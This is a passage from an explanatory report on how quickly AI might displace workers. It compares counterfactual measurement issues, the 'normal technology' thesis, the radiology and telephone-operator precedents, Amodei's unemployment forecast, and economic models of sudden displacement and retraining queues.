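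Unemployment figures may miss them too, as the previous section explained. Employment counts reflect the 18 missing jobs, but they can't show whether the people who might have filled them found equally good work. Researchers can see the change earliest in hiring records, if they can tell a permanent reduction from an ordinary pause.

### Compared with what?

Displacement is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the technology (the counterfactual). The choice of counterfactual can make displacement look slower or faster than it was.

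Esposito and Zhang's figures for 1990 to 2018 show how much the choice of baseline matters. American occupations that shrank lost the equivalent of 11.1 million full-time jobs, which is the right total if they would otherwise have stayed the same size. If every occupation would otherwise have grown as fast as total employment, the shortfall was 29.6 million. That figure is too high if demand for the shrinking occupations' work would have stalled anyway. Neither figure separates losses caused by technology from losses with other causes.

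Studies of AI usually use less exposed workers as the counterfactual. If people who leave exposed occupations move into this comparison group, they are counted twice. For example, if two occupations have 100 workers each and 5 people move from the exposed one to the other, the exposed occupation loses 5 percent of its workers but shrinks by 9.5 percent relative to the other (95/105 ≈ 0.905). Meng and Chen warn that this double counting makes the measured decline too large, and therefore too fast.

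If AI also reduces employment in the comparison group, the measured decline is smaller than AI's actual effect. Massenkoff and McCrory would not attribute a rise in unemployment to AI if the rise were the same for all workers.

Exposure scores add another error. They disagree about some occupations, so at least some scores must put occupations in the wrong group. If a fifth of the workers in each of two equal groups belong in the other one, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6, which makes displacement look slower than it is. The measured gap can also be too large if exposed occupations differ in some other way that hurts employment. Brookings mentions tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers, besides the explanations in the previous section.

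Trends that began before a technology arrived can also be mistaken for its effects. Meng and Chen compared the growth of 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025. Employment grew about 2.7 percent less for each standard deviation of exposure to generative AI. The same calculation for 2016 to 2019, before generative AI was in use, gives a shortfall of 1.6 percent, although that estimate is only borderline significant. Subtracting it leaves about 1.1 percent. When Meng and Chen instead compared occupations only with others in the same broad group, the shortfall was 0.7 percent and indistinguishable from zero.

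## Whether AI could displace workers faster than earlier technologies

Employment data can't yet show how fast AI displaces workers, so forecasts depend mainly on how closely forecasters expect AI to follow earlier technologies. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, divides the debate into two questions, which are how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and how many new jobs the economy will create. Its researchers call the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu "the patient", and Dario Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek "the alarmed".

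### From a better model to a different workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for gradual change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but over decades. In their account, developers improve AI models and then build products from them. People start using the products, and eventually organisations and laws change to make the most of them. They argue that faster progress on models does little to speed up this last stage. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan argued that this stage takes decades and had hardly begun even in software engineering. His main precedent is factories, which took four decades to reorganise around electric motors.

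Narayanan also thinks AI agents are not yet reliable enough to work alone. An agent with a 70 percent success rate might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, so an employer could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten at any task, so someone would have to check all its work. Standard tests don't distinguish between these cases. Narayanan's team found that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability improved by only 5 or 10 percentage points.

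Software engineering is the best test so far, because programmers adopted AI agents early and face few regulations. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide the job into deciding what to build, writing it, and taking responsibility for the result. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased the amount of code eightfold but software releases by only 30 percent. Narayanan estimates that writing code was about a third of the work. If that third takes an eighth of the time and nothing else changes, a developer can finish about 41 percent more projects. Even if writing code took no time, the gain would be only 50 percent.

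This arithmetic holds only if people keep doing the other two thirds. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to, partly because laws and professional norms can require a person to be responsible for the result. They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", so a society that dropped those requirements could change faster than they expect.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own employment evidence also shows fairly fast displacement. They cite Federal Reserve economists who found that the number of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Hiring that never happens counts as displacement too, although Narayanan and Kapoor find the result reassuring because there are no mass layoffs. If this continued for five years, the occupation would be about 14 percent smaller than it would have been without AI.

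### Radiologists and bundles of tasks

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review reports that ten years later, radiologists are in higher demand and short supply, and some American hospitals have backlogs of more than a month. Yet AI is common in the field. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 approved imaging products, for tasks such as flagging urgent scans and helping draft reports.

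Hinton was much more accurate about the technology than about the jobs. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with the patient's history, judge how urgent each case is, discuss it with others and sign the report. In *Messy Jobs* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that the same person has to do together, so AI can take over one task without replacing the worker.

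Radiology shows that good AI need not shrink an occupation within ten years, but an ageing population was increasing demand for scans, so this doesn't mean that other occupations are safe. Narayanan's lecture compares radiologists to bank tellers, whose numbers grew after cash machines arrived. But the number of American tellers has since fallen 44 percent from its 2007 level.

Bundling also explains why job losses start late better than why they would then be slow. AT&T kept its telephone operators for decades partly because their job bundled tasks such as timing calls, writing bills and handling emergencies. When it did replace them, it replaced most of a town's operators in minutes.

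In an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan himself predicted that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely, leaving them the work that nobody has defined in advance. If he is right, the number of jobs that survive will depend on how much of that work there is and whether employers still need as many people to do it.

### The argument from history

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) argues that AI-driven mass unemployment would be unprecedented, because no technology has ever spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for long. It relies partly on research by economist Robert Gordon, who found that since 1300, income per person in the world's most advanced economy has never grown faster than about 2.5 percent a year. If new technology drives growth in the leading economy, slow growth suggests that job destruction was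 slow too.

Fast change need not hurt workers, according to the article. In the mid-twentieth century, American jobs at times shifted between industries or occupations more than twice as fast as they do today, yet people remember a period of rising wages. During the Industrial Revolution, the number of Britons in work grew from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860.

These are national figures, and they leave out most of what happened to Britain's hand spinners, whom nobody counted. For the same reason, The Economist's finding that the mix of British jobs changed little before the 1850s is weak evidence of what happened to the spinners.

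Gordon's ceiling describes technologies that people had to build, install and learn to use at a human pace, so it is weak evidence about a technology that could do some of that work itself. The Economist accepts that mass unemployment could happen. It suggests that the first signs would be growth above 2.5 percent together with weak wages and a jump in profits, and that the job losses would probably come in a recession. An editorial published the same day, *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, urged governments to prepare a safety net.

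### Reasons to expect faster change

Factories had to buy motors and farmers had to buy tractors, but people can use AI on the computers and phones they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this difference matters. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that early internet users had years to get used to the technology while prices fell, whereas new AI abilities reach everyone at once.

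They think this has made adoption only slightly faster, because people who have access to a tool don't necessarily use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. But the same essay reports that use rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT switch to these models automatically. In that case, changing the product removed much of the barrier, and users didn't have to learn anything.

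AI also gets much better every year or two, improving much faster than tractors did. If farmers waited to buy tractors mainly because early models were poor, as Manuelli and Seshadri argue, employers should wait less before adopting AI.

AI may also be able to do part of the reorganising. Changing how a firm works often means replacing its old software, and AI agents write code much faster than people do. In his lecture, Narayanan suggests that if agents learn to build very large programs without serious bugs, each team could have software made for its own needs instead of sharing one product with billions of other users. He still expects this change to take decades, because the software industry and its customers would have to reorganise too.

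Software is also only one obstacle. AT&T, for example, had to rewire its exchanges and persuade regulators to approve new rates, neither of which faster programming would have made easier.

Employers can also cut staff before the technology is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. They take this as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI. But the workers have still lost their jobs, and firms can make cuts based on expectations without first reorganising.

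AI that builds its own successors could speed up displacement further. Narayanan says his framework holds only until such a break, though he doubts that even this would suddenly put everyone out of work. A new medicine, for example, would still need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years. He and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself.

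### Amodei's forecast and "We Must Act Now"

Besides predicting the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, Amodei has said that AI could raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. The Economist puts current unemployment in a group of mostly rich countries at 5 percent, so that would be a rise of 5 to 15 percentage points. As the previous section explained, extra unemployment is roughly extra layoffs per year multiplied by the average time out of work. The table shows the extra yearly layoffs needed to sustain each rise, as a share of the workforce.

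| Average time out of work | Unemployment reaches 10% | Unemployment reaches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10% a year | 30% a year |
| 1 year | 5% a year | 15% a year |
| 2 years | 2.5% a year | 7.5% a year |

In the first section's faster illustration, AI automates 30 percent of jobs, taking ten years to go from 10 to 90 percent of that total, and losses peak at 3.3 percent of jobs a year. Even at that pace, unemployment would reach 10 percent only if every lost job meant a layoff and people took about a year and a half to find work. For Amodei's forecast to come true, AI would therefore have to spread faster than that, automate more jobs, or leave people unemployed for unusually long.

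In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), they wrote that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. They wrote that the resulting economic change could be bigger than the Industrial Revolution while "unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame", and that the risks include large-scale job displacement. They called for research and for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

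Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement, and its signers included sixteen Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke were among them (The Decoder). The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026).

Because the statement describes what AI "may" and "could" do, people with very different forecasts could sign it. Korinek, who is on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, said that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, but AI may allow only a few years. Acemoglu, one of "the patient", stressed redirecting AI to benefit workers. The signatures are good evidence that leading economists take a fast transition seriously, but not that most of them expect one.

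### How steady progress can cause a sudden loss

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), economists and AI researchers at Google DeepMind, show in *Organizing Intelligence* how AI could improve steadily and still displace workers suddenly. In their model, people and AI agents form competing firms. A firm's output per worker depends on its members' skills and on how well they coordinate, which determines how large the firm can grow before it becomes inefficient. A firm can run as many copies of an AI as it is willing to pay for, but the supply of people is fixed.

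One of the two ways people can lose work in this model is gradually, at firms that employ both people and AI. These firms replace a few more people each time the AI improves. In one example, such a firm cuts its human specialists from about 4.6 to none (the model allows fractions of a worker) as the AI's skill rises from 3 to 3.3.

The other way is for firms that use only AI to drive human firms out of business. Let *H* be output per person in the best human firm and *w* the lowest wage people will accept. Let *A* be output per AI copy in the best AI-only firm and *r* the cost of running one copy. Human firms survive as long as

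*H* / *w* > *A* / *r*

In the paper's example, *w* and *r* both equal 1, and the AI's skill stays fixed while its coordination improves. The table's outputs come from the paper's formula for output per worker.

| AI's coordination score | Output per AI copy | Output per human specialist | Specialists employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 12 of 12 |
| 0.84 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 12 of 12 |
| 0.86 | 14.1 | 13.8 | None |

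The last step is smaller than the one before it, but it makes AI-only firms cheaper, and every specialist loses their job. The specialists get some warning, because competition from AI firms first pushes their wages down from more than a tenth above the minimum they will accept to about 3 percent above it. Handloom weavers' pay also collapsed while many of them were still working.

Imas and colleagues add that unemployment in a single economy can rise gradually at first and later jump. This can happen as AI gets better at coordinating and firms that use both people and AI lose their advantage over firms that use only one. A few years of small job losses would therefore be poor evidence that later losses will also be small.

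However, the model does not show how long displacement would take. Employment falls suddenly as AI's abilities rise, but real AI-only firms would need time to find customers, raise money and obtain licences. The example also gives every specialist the same productivity and minimum wage. If these varied, some human firms would close earlier than others and employment would fall less steeply.

Imas and colleagues stress that they are not forecasting, and they describe today's AI agents as fairly poor at coordinating. One study they cite found that teams of agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks. In September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

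There are already small examples of displacement between firms. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Chegg, which sells homework help, and Stack Overflow, where programmers ask each other questions. Both laid off workers after people turned to AI instead, so the companies' own pace of adopting AI made little difference.

### What a faster transition costs

In Levy Yeyati's model from the first section, AI eventually automates 35 percent of work, and automation takes either 14.6 or 4.4 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of that total. Displacement peaks at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year on the slower path and 8.75 percent on the faster one.

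Displaced workers join a queue for retraining and new jobs. If *U* is the share of the workforce in the queue and *Z* is the largest share the system can handle in a year, then the share who complete it each year is

*Z* × (1 − e^(−1.26 × *U* / *Z*))

In the main version, *Z* equals the slower path's peak of 2.6 percent. Retraining takes about nine and a half months when almost nobody else is waiting. The average time rises to about a year when 1 percent of the workforce is in the queue, and to nearly four years when 10 percent is.

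A long wait makes retiring or claiming disability benefits more attractive. Faster adoption also puts more retrained workers on the job market at the same time, which lowers wages where they are looking for work. For both reasons, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 to 26 percent.

Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner, so Levy Yeyati calculated how much AI would have to raise labour productivity between the start of the transition and full adoption to offset the extra losses. For market output, the break-even gain is 12.0 percent. People leaving the labour force account for about 8.1 percentage points of this, and time spent in the queue accounts for 3.8.

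The break-even gain for welfare is lower, at 7.2 percent, because people who stop working gain free time, which Levy Yeyati values at 58 percent of the earnings they give up. That leaves 42 percent of the loss from exits, or about 3.4 points, while the loss from waiting stays the same.

Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of AI's effect on productivity. The time savings that workers report imply a gain of 1.4 percent, and projections from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, imply 4.1 or 9.4 percent over ten years. Only the highest estimate passes the welfare threshold, and none passes the threshold for output.

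But those estimates may be too low if AI automates 35 percent of work. The model starts with a tenth of that automation already done, so the work that needs people falls from 96.5 to 65 percent of the original total. If AI cost almost nothing and everyone found equally productive work, output per worker would rise by nearly half, far above either threshold. The case against speed is therefore strongest when AI replaces many workers but either produces little more than they did or costs nearly as much.

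The thresholds also depend on how many people the economy can retrain each year:

| Yearly capacity, share of workforce | Break-even gain, welfare | Break-even gain, output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% (main version) | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The cost of speed falls again at the lowest capacity because so many workers give up even on the slower path. Nobody knows the true capacity. The main version would handle about 4.5 million Americans a year, but the main federal training programme trained only 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. Most people find new work without such a programme, so the economy's real capacity is far higher than the training figure, but that figure doesn't show how much higher.

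Total automation matters about as much. The welfare threshold falls to 3.8 percent if AI eventually automates 25 percent of work instead of 35 percent, and rises to 9.9 percent if it automates 45 percent. Valuing free time at 30 percent of lost earnings raises the threshold to 9.5 percent, while valuing it at 72 percent lowers the threshold to 6.1 percent. Levy Yeyati's other checks, such as a different formula for the queue, leave the threshold between 6.5 and 8.0 percent.

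The model also assumes that every automated job sends a worker into the queue, so attrition absorbs none of the losses, and these checks don't test that assumption. The slower path's peak of 2.6 percent a year is below the first section's cautious attrition rate of 4 percent, so it might require few layoffs if the losses were spread evenly. The faster path's 8.75 percent is more than twice that rate. The model therefore probably exaggerates how many people give up under either path, but it may understate how much speed matters.

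### When slower automation is better

An employer who automates a job has little reason to consider how this affects other people looking for work. In the main version of Levy Yeyati's model, displacing one extra worker at the peak of the slower path costs society the equivalent of 2.5 years of average earnings. About half is the worker's own loss, and the other half falls on people who have to wait longer for a job. If the worker is displaced five years later, the cost to others drops from 1.29 to 0.46 years of earnings, partly because the queue for jobs has changed and partly because the model gives less weight to later losses. Some employers will therefore automate at the peak even though society would be better off if they waited.

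Levy Yeyati cites two earlier studies that reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Beraja and Zorzi (2025) showed that automation can be too fast when displaced workers are slow to find new work and can't easily borrow. Suppose a worker loses 40 percent of her pay for three years and then recovers fully. If she can borrow freely, she can spread the loss over 30 years and cut her spending by about 4 percent. If she can't, she has to live on 60 percent of her old pay for three years. Her employer saves the same amount in both cases, so it has no reason to automate later when workers can't borrow.

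Lehr and Restrepo (2022) found that society gains when shocks from technology or trade arrive gradually, provided workers have difficulty adjusting. If they could adjust easily, delay would only postpone the benefits. The case for slowing automation therefore depends on the obstacles workers face, which governments could also reduce directly. In Levy Yeyati's model, doubling retraining capacity cuts the cost that an extra displaced worker imposes on others from 1.29 to 0.31 years of earnings. Capacity takes time to build, so this works best if governments start before displacement peaks.

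People who want more time also disagree about what to slow. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would welcome slower AI development if the whole world could coordinate it, but sees no such agreement (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*). Narayanan and Kapoor would leave development alone and use liability law and regulation to control how employers deploy AI. Their approach is closer to what the economic models support, since workers lose jobs when employers use AI, not when laboratories invent it. Governments could also target the rules at particular occupations and relax them as displaced workers find new jobs.
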